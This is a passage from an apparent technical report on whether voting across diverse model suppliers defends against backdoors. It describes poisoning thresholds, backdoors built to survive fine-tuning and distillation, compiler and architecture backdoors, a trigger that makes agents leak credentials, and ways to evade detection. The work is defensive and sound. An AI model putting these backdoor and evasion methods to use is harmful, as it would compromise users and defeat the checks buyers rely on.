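Suppliers process their data differently, so the same poison may not get through every pipeline. To get $n$ poisoned documents past a pipeline that lets through a share $p$ of attempts, an attacker has to try about $n/p$ pages. With Graf and colleagues' estimate for Dolma 3 and a target of 250 documents, that is about 190,000 pages. If supplier A's pipeline matches that estimate and supplier B's is ten times as strict, reaching the target at B takes about 1.9 million pages, which would also put about 2,500 poisoned documents in A's data. Since two votes out of three are enough, the attacker needs only as many pages as it takes to reach the target at the second most lenient supplier.

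A filter that removes the whole source is more useful. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments before training, which would block all poison planted there. Rewriting text with another model, as some developers now do, removed crude poison such as gibberish but left about two thirds of planted false claims.

Post-training can weaken a backdoor too, although experiments disagree about whether larger models lose more or less of it. Graf and colleagues planted comments favouring one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before post-training, their 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the planted brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, and larger models lost proportionally more of the effect than small ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite with their file-path trigger, whose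 success rate after clean post-training rose from 13% in the smallest model to 93% in the largest. The experiments planted different behaviours in different ways, and a general preference may be easier to remove than a fixed response to a trigger. A buyer therefore can't assume that post-training will remove the effects of poisoned data.

In the *SilentCall* experiments, when the number of poisoned examples was close to the threshold, whether the model learned the backdoor also depended on the random starting point of the training run. Two suppliers could therefore train the same model on the same poisoned data and only one end up with the backdoor. An attacker can remove that uncertainty by adding more poisoned examples.

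No published study appears to have counted how many separately built commercial models one poisoned source compromised. The nearest measurement is in an appendix to *Pick Your Poison*, for which Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine language models from five families on the same small sets of poisoned examples. They reported loss, which is close to zero when a model gives the attacker's response a very high probability, but not how often the attacks on these nine models succeeded. For a backdoor meant to make models output a command, the best of ten randomly chosen sets reduced the loss to 0.006 on Mistral-7B but only to 2.869 on a small Llama model. Sets selected to work well on one Llama model beat the random sets on six of the nine others for two backdoors, and on four for a third.

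These numbers fit neither extreme. One poisoned dataset would probably not compromise every supplier equally, but a two-of-three vote fails well before that.

### One propaganda network, ten chatbots

One actor's material has reached many companies' models, though it was propaganda and not a backdoor. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper by the developers of a language model, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into AI training data rather than to attract readers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and they repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. The chatbots came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and three smaller companies, according to The Decoder.

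Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so poisoned training data may not explain this result. Nukta reported that seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, which suggests that they found the articles while answering. A search engine or chatbot company can block a site from such searches within a day, but removing the site's influence from a trained model may require retraining it.

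Evidence for the training route is thinner. DFRLab, a group that investigates disinformation, reported in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that it had found the network's articles in Common Crawl and signs that models had absorbed them. It called this early evidence. Its *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia editors had cited the network's sites. So the material has entered two sources that many developers use. Whether it reached a given model depends on the developer. The TildeOpen team removed the network from its training data and believed it was the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way.

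More recent tests of chatbots had conflicting results. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of their answers. The questions were about subjects with little mainstream coverage, where a web search finds mostly those sites. But *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that six chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda when the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked them 30 questions based on it. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two tests, since a chatbot that finds several good sources can use them to identify a false story.

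If a company lets three language models vote and all three search the web for the same question, one planted page can mislead the majority, even if all three suppliers trained on clean data. The carmaker's sign classifiers don't search the web, so for them only the training data matters.

### What the three sign suppliers have to keep apart

A sign classifier may learn from two kinds of data. The task data are labelled pictures of road signs. Some suppliers will also pretrain the network on general pictures from the web, so that it learns about edges, shapes and lighting before it trains on signs.

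Task data should be the first priority. Someone who can add labelled pictures to a traffic-sign dataset chooses both the sticker and the wrong answer, as in the original stop-sign experiment, and there is no later stage of training to weaken the link between them. Wang and Feizi's experiments suggest that adding clean pictures would not help much, since a few hundred poisoned pictures among more than a million were enough to plant a backdoor.

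If a voter requires $m$ matching answers, no single data source should be used to train more than $m-1$ versions. With a two-of-three vote, each collection of sign pictures may go to only one supplier. With five suppliers and a majority of three, two could share a collection, but an attacker who poisoned it would then need only one of the three unpoisoned classifiers to make the same mistake on the same sign.

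Suppliers can each collect their own pictures of road signs because the task needs comparatively few. The stop-sign experiment used fewer than 9,000, and three suppliers could each take more than that on their own roads. Researchers, however, commonly share datasets, and at least four of the studies of voting and redundancy described earlier trained on German traffic signs. A supplier that began with a research prototype may have kept the prototype's training data.

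Suppliers that use separate photographs could still end up with the same backdoor if the same people label them. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. A labelling firm that works for all three suppliers could label stickered stop signs as speed limits in three otherwise unrelated collections. The carmaker's own test pictures should be separate as well. If they came from the poisoned public set, they might include stickered signs with false labels, and the test would then score a backdoored classifier's wrong answers as correct.

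Shared pretraining data is a weaker route for this attack. The poisoner has to plant a link between a sticker and a wrong reading without controlling the labels the supplier will use later, and the link then has to survive training on thousands of clean signs. Carlini and colleagues' attack on LAION-400M succeeded on a model that had no such further training. Hu and colleagues' agents show that such a link can survive in language models, but there is no comparable test with road signs. The carmaker could reasonably insist on separate task data from all three suppliers and treat shared pretraining pictures as a smaller, unmeasured risk. It can avoid that risk by choosing suppliers who train only on their own photographs.

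A company buying language models has less choice. Its suppliers can each collect their own examples for post-training, but pretraining requires more text than any of them could produce alone, and much of that text will come from the same web.

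## Can shared base models or training software put the same backdoor in every version?

Suppliers that share no training data can still deliver the same backdoor if they start from the same base model, a pretrained model that others develop further. Many companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. One supplier might fine-tune a downloaded model on medical records while another fine-tunes it on contracts, and each would sell the result under its own name. The two products would behave differently in ordinary use, but both would start out with any backdoor in the original model.

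*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its developer started with another model's weights and then trained the model further, compressed it or merged it with other models. Copying only the architecture or the code does not count.

### Products whose origins came out later

A buyer cannot always tell which model a product is built on. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without naming its base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the base was Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and that this came out only after Kimi employees investigated. Cursor admitted it within days, and an employee said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining,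 mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning. A buyer who paired Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 at launch, expecting two independent votes, would have paired a model with its own base.

Developers sometimes borrow only part of a model. In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped Naver Cloud from a project to build independent national models. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), Naver's scores were good enough, but it had used the vision encoder, the part that processes pictures, from Alibaba's Qwen without changing the weights. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* traces the dispute to claims that the encoders in Naver's model and Qwen had closely matching weights. Naver replied that it could switch to an encoder of its own. A backdoor in a borrowed encoder could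 affect every product that contains it, and using the encoder without retraining leaves the backdoor intact.

A shared architecture is weaker evidence of common ancestry. Rakuten (2026) announced a Japanese model with about 700 billion parameters, developed by "leveraging the best from the open source community". The page for a compressed copy, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, lists the architecture as DeepSeek-V3. That alone doesn't show that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights, because anyone can train a model with a published architecture from scratch.

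Derived models are concentrated in a few families. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted the fine-tuned models and other adaptations that people upload to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In February 2026, 69% of the new ones came from Qwen models and 11% from Meta's Llama. If three suppliers chose their base models independently in these proportions, the chance that at least two chose Qwen would be

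$$0.69^3+3(0.69)^2(0.31)\approx0.77$$

and all three would choose it about a third of the time. Qwen is a large family, though, with 66 models in its third generation alone, so two suppliers that both use Qwen may have started from different weights. The count also relies on uploaders to declare the base model, and it misses products whose weights never appear on the site. Usage is less concentrated than uploads. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models produced 31% of the open-model text that passed through the gateway OpenRouter, and Xiaomi's produced 27%.

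### How much of a backdoor survives the supplier's own training?

A shared base model defeats the vote only if the backdoor survives in enough of the products built on it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured backdoor survival in coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in three open models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When an agent read code containing a certain comment, it issued a command that sent the user's stored credentials to the attacker.

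The researchers then trained the models as an honest developer would, first fine-tuning them on 5,000 examples of agents solving programming problems. This cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for solving problems, left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second version of the attack, the attacker prepared the backdoor to withstand honest training, without access to the developer's data. The final rates were 22%, 76% and 36%.

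Suppose a company has three coding agents vote on each command before it runs. The table is calculated from the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, assuming that each agent built on the shared base responds to the trigger independently of the others.

| Backdoor in the base model | One agent responds | Two agents share the base, both respond | Three share the base, at least two respond |
|---|---|---|---|
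| Ordinary | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Prepared to withstand training | 76% | 58% | 85% |

If the agents all responded to the trigger in the same situations, the rates in the last two columns would match those of a single agent. Honest training therefore gives some protection against an ordinary backdoor, but an attacker who can put the comment in many files gets many attempts. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, at least one of fifty independent attempts would succeed 87% of the time. When three agents share a base with the prepared backdoor, the attack is more likely to succeed against their vote than against a single agent.

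The attacker can also choose a favourable place for the trigger. The ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked 20% of the time when the comment appeared at a random point in the task, but only 2% when it appeared at the first opportunity.

Zhan and colleagues' largest model would probably have aroused suspicion. After they planted the ordinary backdoor, the share of problems it solved on a standard test fell from 33.7% to 6.7% and did not recover. The 7-billion-parameter model had solved none of the problems beforehand, so its score could not fall.

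In another experiment, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input and makes the model reveal its confidential instructions. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model's accuracy on that task did not reveal the backdoor, since it sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

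The steps developers often take to preserve a base model's skills can also preserve a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that a purpose-built backdoor kept 99% to 100% of its effect through further fine-tuning. Updating the whole model on new tasks without examples of the old one reduced the backdoor's success rate to 67%, but also reduced accuracy on the old task to 81%. Freezing some of the weights largely protected that accuracy and left the backdoor fully intact.

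*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes the attack closest to the carmaker's case, in which the target is a pretrained vision encoder. The attacker simulates a buyer's fine-tuning and looks for a trigger that does nothing in the original encoder but works in the fine-tuned copies. The attacker then trains the backdoor into the encoder and suppresses its visible effects before release. A sign supplier that tested the downloaded encoder would find no backdoor, and its own fine-tuning would then activate it. Three suppliers that fine-tuned the same encoder could each activate the same backdoor without knowing it.

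A shared base model is a greater risk to the carmaker than shared pretraining pictures, because someone who controls the model's weights can fine-tune it on road-sign pictures, as the suppliers will, and keep adjusting the original weights until the backdoor survives the fine-tuning.

### When one supplier trains on another's outputs

A supplier can also learn from a competitor's model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a "teacher" model's answers to many prompts and trains a "student" model to imitate them. If the developer can also get the teacher's probabilities for each token, training the student to imitate those too gives it more information than the text alone.

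Ordinary backdoors seldom pass from teacher to student during distillation when the prompts contain no trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used a popular set of ordinary instructions to distill six backdoored Llama 2 models, each into a clean model. The backdoored models answered harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger. The attacks worked 10% to 93% of the time on the teachers, but at most 6% of the time on the students. The triggers were mostly rare strings that hardly ever appeared in the instructions, so the teachers' answers showed almost no sign of the backdoor.

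De Muri and colleagues then designed a trigger that could pass from teacher to student during distillation. It combined several common words that rarely appear together. Each word slightly raised the teacher's probability of a harmful answer, and the student learned to link the words to harmful answers from those small changes. The attack succeeded on students up to about 60% of the time, and sometimes worked well even when the attacker guessed wrong about which instructions the developer would use.

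If A has a backdoor that always responds to its trigger, and B and C are both students of A, a two-of-three vote fails when at least one student also responds. If each student independently responds 60% of the time, the vote fails 84% of the time. At 6%, it fails about 12% of the time, although some of those responses would have occurred without a trigger.

The attack relied on the teacher's token probabilities, which many of the newest commercial models do not return. A supplier that trains only on text from a competitor's model is less exposed to this attack. The text can still carry a backdoor if triggers get into the prompts, for example because the supplier collected some of the prompts from users.

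In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested that case. They put a two-letter trigger in 150 of 3,000 prompts, and the backdoored teachers answered those prompts with a fixed refusal. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the students gave the same refusal 95% to 97% of the time in all three model families tested. When it was inserted at a random place, the rate ranged from 16% to 79%.

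For some models, the poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor without a teacher. Llama and Gemma models trained on the same prompts with human-written answers, except for the 150 triggered prompts, which were paired with the refusal. These models gave the refusal 87% to 93% of the time when the trigger came at the end of the prompt. A smaller Qwen model did need the teacher. It refused about 10% of the time without one, 62% after training on the teacher's text, and 95% when it also trained on the teacher's probabilities.

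These backdoors also responded to strings other than their triggers. The Qwen teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused 99% of requests that ended with a different two-letter string. A backdoor that responds to almost any odd ending would also respond to another attacker's trigger, so two attackers would not need to choose the same trigger.

### Traits hidden in strings of numbers

A teacher model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment, in which a teacher told to love cats continued sequences of random numbers. The researchers discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite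 animal.

The effect mostly depends on the teacher and student models sharing a common ancestor. It almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by GPT-4o. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) states that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even then. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that come before the conversation. In one test, a Qwen model named wolves 98% of the time when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but 13% when there were none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

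Later work found a way to pass a preference between unrelated models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) replaced the number sequences with short answers to ordinary instructions. They told the teacher to favour a certain person, country or religion, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. Student models from other companies still picked up the preference. When Google's Gemma 3 was the teacher and Ronald Reagan was the subject, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of the test answers, Meta's Llama 3.1 in 74% and Google's newer Gemma 4 in 6%. The rate was zero after training on clean answers.

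Filtering did little to stop this. Even with a full description of the attack, the filtering model flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples. Having another model reword every answer weakened the effect in most cases but didn't remove it.

Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger. They poisoned half of its 50,000 training examples, and students favoured Catholicism more strongly when the question mentioned Reagan. The trigger was imprecise, since references to the United States also had some effect.

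The strength of the transfer depended on the proportion of poisoned examples. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Clean data can therefore dilute this kind of poison, unlike the kind that plants a fixed trigger. A supplier that takes a small share of its training examples from a competitor is probably at little risk. One that trains mostly on a single competitor's answers is more exposed, and if both companies also started from the same base model, the buyer should hesitate to count their models as two versions.

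### Adding a backdoor after training

After training, a model usually passes through more software before anyone uses it. A converter rewrites it in a format other programs can read, and a compiler turns it into fast instructions for a particular chip. Both work on the computational graph, the list of operations that turns an input into an output.

A compromised converter or compiler can add a branch to the model's graph that checks each input for a trigger. If the trigger is present, the branch replaces the model's output with the attacker's. Otherwise it does nothing. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a compiler-level attack of this type, ImpNet, which leaves accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. The supplier's training data and original weights are clean, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor.

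A carmaker that buys classifiers from three unrelated suppliers can still introduce the same backdoor into all of them if it compiles them for the same chip with a compromised compiler. The compiler could add a branch to each classifier that recognises a yellow square and outputs "speed limit". It would need to know which output means "speed limit" in each classifier, but that information often comes with the model.

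A backdoor branch can also enter earlier, through the code that defines the architecture. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment that reset all the weights of a backdoored network and retrained it on clean pictures. The branch still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with under 2% for an ordinary backdoor in the weights. So two suppliers that train from scratch can still share a backdoor if they copied the same code. In a related user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

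It is unclear how often this happens in practice. A scan of 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face flagged suspicious issues in 51,700 models, some of which appeared to contain such branches. No public analysis has shown that any of those branches can be triggered.

Even an honest compiler can activate a backdoor that the model's supplier prepared. Compilers reorder and combine arithmetic to save time, which changes the rounding. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) designed models that amplify these tiny differences when the trigger is present. The trigger had no effect before compilation, when four backdoor detectors found nothing, but it worked every time after compilation on six models and three commercial compilers. The buyer should therefore test the compiled model, although ordinary tests would still miss the trigger. A single dishonest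 supplier can prepare only its own model this way, so the other versions can outvote it unless they share a base model.

Hosting is another shared component. A company that runs all three models on the same service relies on that service to load the right files and return the right answers. One kind of branch that Childress and colleagues describe lets an attacker interfere with other customers' requests when a server processes them in the same batch as the attacker's. The attacker can then change a victim's answer without adding anything to the victim's input.

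### What attackers have done so far

Attackers have repeatedly compromised popular machine-learning packages, mainly to steal credentials. LiteLLM, a library, lets programs call language models from many suppliers through one interface, so a company that has several models vote might well use it. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in October 2026 an attacker used an accidentally published key to take control of the project and release a malicious version. That version stayed on the main public index of Python packages for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times.

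Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Martin describes theft, but no altered models or answers. However, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that the release could also load code from elsewhere. With such code, an attacker might have changed every model's answers before they reached the voter.

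It was the second such attack on LiteLLM that year. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) describes two malicious versions released in March, when the package had three million downloads a day. Those versions also stole credentials and could install further malicious programs.

Attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, on 30 April 2026. According to Sonatype's *Malicious PyTorch Lightning Packages Found on PyPI* (2026), two malicious releases collected developers' credentials and published infected package versions. This is closer to the carmaker's problem, because all three suppliers might use the same training library, which could in principle alter the data or the weights. An attacker could also use stolen credentials to get into a supplier's storage and replace a finished model.

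Attackers have also tampered with model files themselves. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face. Five contained altered chat templates and a program for taking control of Windows computers. A chat template arranges a conversation into the text a model reads, so changing it can change the model's answers without touching its weights. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times.

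### Checking one compiler with another

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to a login program. The compiler also recognises its own source code and puts the same trick into every new copy of itself. Its source code can therefore be clean, so reading it does not reveal the backdoor, and recompiling it with the same compiler does not remove it.

David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an independent source. Call the suspect compiler $A$ and its source code $s$, and let $T$ be the second compiler. The check has three steps:

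1. Compile $s$ with $T$. This gives a new compiler, $X_1$.
2. Compile $s$ with $X_1$. This gives $X_2$.
3. Compile $s$ with $A$, and compare the result with $X_2$ bit by bit.

$X_1$ and $A$ will usually contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But if both faithfully follow $s$, they must produce identical output from the same input. If $A$ secretly adds something when it compiles itself, the outputs will differ. $T$ can have backdoors of its own, as long as none of them affects this check in the same way. Voting with models relies on a similar assumption.

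The comparison works only if compiling the same source code in the same way always gives exactly the same file. Otherwise the results could differ without any tampering, so a mismatch would not prove that there was a backdoor.

Models rarely meet this condition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a compiler that replaces $0.3-0.1$ with $0.2$. The two are mathematically equal, but in standard double-precision arithmetic the subtraction gives 0.19999999999999998. In each of their 18 combinations of model, compiler and hardware, the compiled model's outputs differed slightly from the original's, though the labels matched on all 100 test inputs. Comparing labels instead of bits would allow for rounding differences, but it would miss a dormant backdoor.

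Training makes the problem worse because each step builds on the rounding errors of the last. Those errors can vary between runs, since chips that do many calculations in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. Two honest runs with the same data and settings can therefore end with different weights. Even if the weights matched exactly, the data could have been poisoned or the random numbers tampered with.

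Wheeler's method can still check the software, because a compiler for models is an ordinary program. If its developers make its build reproducible, an independent compiler can show whether the program matches its published source code. Someone also has to check that source code for deliberate sabotage. For the models, the practical alternative is to compile each version with a different tool and let the voter compare the results.

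As with datasets, no two versions in a two-of-three vote should share any component in the table. This is hardest to achieve for the last two rows, because the buyer often chooses one gateway and one host for convenience.

| Shared component | What it could compromise | Diversity that removes the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every version that learns from it | Separately collected and labelled data |
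| Base model or borrowed encoder | Every version built on it, if the backdoor survives further training | Base models that different organisations trained from scratch |
| Architecture code | Every version that uses it, even after retraining from scratch | Independently written model code |
| Teacher model | Its students, especially if triggers appear in the prompts or the attacker designed the backdoor for distillation | A different teacher for each version, or none |
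| Training library | The data or weights of every version trained with it | Different training frameworks with separate dependencies |
| Converter or compiler | Every version it processes, after training | A different converter and compiler for each version |
| Library or gateway that calls the models | Every answer that passes through it on the way to the voter | Separate connections using different software |
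| Hosting service | The files and answers of every version it runs | Separate hosts with separate credentials |

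## How can a buyer check independence, and what may a safety argument claim?

A carmaker that insists on separate data, base models and tools must still take much of what its suppliers say on trust. But it can compare the models they deliver, and researchers have built several tests for doing this before the models are used.

### Comparing models before use

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, start with a buyer who sends the same training data and the same task to two providers. The buyer then searches for a small pattern that drives the two returned models apart. Pasting the pattern $p$ onto a clean picture $x$ gives

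$$x' = m\odot p+(1-m)\odot x$$

where the mask $m$ sets which pixels change. The search adjusts $m$ and $p$ to push a model towards a single answer, to make the two models' internal activity as different as possible, and to keep the patch small. It measures the difference with centred kernel alignment, which is 1 if two models arrange a set of pictures in the same way internally. In the deepest layer of one image network, the value was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 when a backdoor was involved.

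Models without backdoors also have natural weak spots, which the search can mistake for a backdoor. The buyer therefore fine-tunes both models on a tenth of the clean data. If the pattern's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the method classifies the model as backdoored, because training on clean data tends to weaken a backdoor more than a natural weak spot. In six test settings, this step cut the false alarm rate from 10–30% to zero.

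On CIFAR-10, the method classified all 40 models correctly for each of three attacks. Wang and colleagues report that it improved accuracy over the best earlier detectors by 5.4% for ordinary classifiers, 1.6% for models that match images with text, and 11.9% for models that write about images. They call these improvements relative, so the figures may not be percentage points.

They also assume that the provider does not know how the check works. A provider who did know could defeat the fine-tuning step by using Goldwasser and colleagues' conversion, which makes a network immune to further training. The trigger would then work equally well before and after fine-tuning, so the method would classify the model as clean.

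The replicated-training defence, which looks for clusters among models from several providers, did face attackers who knew about it. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, eight of sixteen providers were malicious, each with its own backdoor, and the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. Attackers who tried to make their models resemble clean ones failed to get past it. The buyer can save money by repeating only part of the training. If training takes $T$ steps and the buyer has $n$ providers repeat $m$ stretches of $k$ steps each, then

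$$\Pr[\text{check covers a given step}]=\frac{mk}{T},\qquad \text{extra steps}=mk(n-1)$$

In the CIFAR-10 test, training consisted of 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. With three providers, repeating nine stretches adds 40% to the training computation but gives only a 20% chance of covering an attack confined to a single step. Repeating all 45 stretches covers every step but triples the computation.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer. It orders a model from a training service, specifies the data and the method, and checks the model it receives. The researchers look for backdoors triggered by natural pictures from outside the task. One of their poisoned models classified fruit and vegetables as horses.

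The authority first trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models of its own. It measures how far the ordered model's outputs are from those of each clean model, takes the median, and calls the model poisoned if this exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the one that best separates the authority's own clean and poisoned models, as measured by

$$J=\text{share of poisoned models caught}+\text{share of clean models passed}-1$$

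Guessing gives a $J$ of 0 and perfect sorting gives 1. On two image collections, the best settings reached 0.86 with ordinary training and 1 when the authority ordered adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered pictures.

Berta and colleagues then let the provider adapt by first training a clean model and teaching the poisoned one to imitate it on clean pictures. In a test set where 15 of the 25 poisoned models used this trick, $J$ fell to 0.68 with 28 reference models and 0.72 with 180. The higher figure means that the authority judged about 86% of models correctly. Building the reference pool takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. The authority can reuse its threshold as long as the test task stays secret, because a provider that recognises the order can supply a clean model.

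All these methods need an agreed dataset and training procedure, because they treat departures from the agreed training as suspicious. They suit a buyer who rents computing power, but the carmaker wants suppliers with different pictures and different code, whose honest models will differ in many ways. Even a small difference in method can cause a false alarm. A test in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), until the researchers rescaled the measurements. Comparing internal activity also requires access to the model's internals, and a developer who has to check a traffic-sign model may have only an executable file or an API (*DeBackdoor*, 2025).

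### Why a second model does not expose an undetectable backdoor

These comparisons also can't detect a backdoor that meets the cryptographic definition of undetectability. If the buyer could have trained the honest model used in an efficient comparison, then training it and running the comparison is itself an efficient test of the delivered model. The definition covers every such test, so the comparison flags a backdoored model almost exactly as often as it would flag an honestly trained delivered model. The same is true with a pool of 28 or 1,000 reference models, as long as the buyer could have trained them all.

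The argument is weaker if the honest model comes from a supplier whose data or expertise the buyer could not match. The signature-based backdoor's guarantee covers much of this gap for a buyer who can only send queries, because it holds even if the buyer can also query the original clean model. Another supplier's model is less useful for comparison than the original, because it also differs from the backdoored model for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

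Comparing the versions before use is still worthwhile where possible, because many attackers will use cruder backdoors. But the main benefit of diversity comes at run time, when a real trigger makes the versions disagree.

### Logging disagreements

If classifier A reads "speed limit" where B and C read "stop", the car should save the exact image each classifier received, each classifier's answer and a record of which model files were running, so that engineers can replay the event. If the sign had a sticker on it, they can then copy the sticker onto other pictures of stop signs. If A misreads those as well, the sticker is probably a trigger.

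Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) automated much of this work in *BEAGLE*. Given a few captured attack inputs, their method separates the trigger from the clean picture, groups similar triggers, and builds a scanner for the same type of backdoor in other models. They evaluated it on 2,532 models and ten attacks. A log of disagreements could also supply the labelled triggers that Kaneko's defender needs to reconstruct a trigger rule.

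How much a captured input reveals depends on the backdoor. In the random-feature constructions, the attacker adds the same secret key to every input, so anyone with the original and altered inputs can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. With a signature-based backdoor, replaying the captured input reproduces the failure but doesn't help anyone make another trigger, so the failure could look like an isolated mistake.

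Disagreements caused by ordinary errors will greatly outnumber those caused by attacks. The three networks that Gao and colleagues trained on German signs were right on 94.17%, 97.37% and 98.13% of the test pictures. The three must therefore disagree on at least 3.96% of the pictures, the gap between the best and the worst, and on at most 10.33%, if no two ever err on the same picture. At those rates, a car that reads 200 signs a day would log between 8 and 21 disagreements a day without any attack, and a fleet of 10,000 cars would log roughly 80,000 to 200,000. If fifty of the cars drove past a sign bearing an attacker's sticker, the disagreements over that sign would make up less than 0.1% of the day's total.

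Detecting objects in a whole scene produces even more disagreement. In the driving simulator that Nagao and Machida used, at least one of three detectors was right on 93.2% of detections, but all three were right on only 70.0%. So on about 23% of detections, some detectors were right and others were wrong. With five detectors, this rose to about 33%.

The carmaker can narrow the search by reviewing only dangerous misreadings. The three sign networks made 82 of these in total on 6,315 pictures, so this would reduce the log to at most 1.3% of readings. The carmaker can also compare readings of the same sign over time. If every car read a sign correctly last week and one version now misreads it in many cars, someone may have altered the sign. A branch growing across it could have the same effect, but an inspector at the site can tell the difference. An attacker can also try to hide a real attack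 by putting stickers on hundreds of unimportant signs to flood the log.

### What to ask the suppliers

The buyer's questions should follow the routes by which one cause can reach several versions.

| Subject | What to ask | What the buyer can check | What stays unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Which weights, encoders or teacher models did you use? | Similarity between the delivered weights | Whether the supplier trained on a competitor's outputs |
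| Data | Which collections, download dates and labelling firms? | Overlap between suppliers' lists, and hashes of public files | Whether the list is complete |
| Tools | Which libraries, converters and compilers, in which versions? | Whether the software matches its published source code | What actually ran during training |
| Staff | Who could change the data or weights, including contractors? | Ownership, contracts and access records | Bribery and secret collusion |
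| Hosting | Where are the model files, and who holds the passwords? | Hashes of delivered files, and separate accounts | What a remote server runs for a given request |

Ancestry is the easiest to test independently, at least for language models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a network's internal units can be reordered without changing what it computes. The test shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the original order matches the other model better than the shuffled orders do. If the two models started from separate random weights, the original order should match no better than a typical shuffled one.

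Among 21 models with the same architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs. They worked even when one model had trained on another 750 billion tokens. A supplier could evade this version by reordering a model's units, so Zhu and colleagues built another that first matches up the units of the two models. It also works across architectures and can identify individual borrowed layers. However, both versions count two models as independent if they began from different random weights, even if they learned from the same data or one imitated the other's outputs. Two models could therefore pass even if both had trained on the same poisoned dataset.

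Without the weights, a buyer has to work from outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a model agrees with its suspected parent more often than unrelated control models do. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses records of the order in which a model saw its training data. Developers may refuse to disclose these records because of copyright claims or competition, so the paper suggests disclosing only part of them, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests are also somewhat costly to run.

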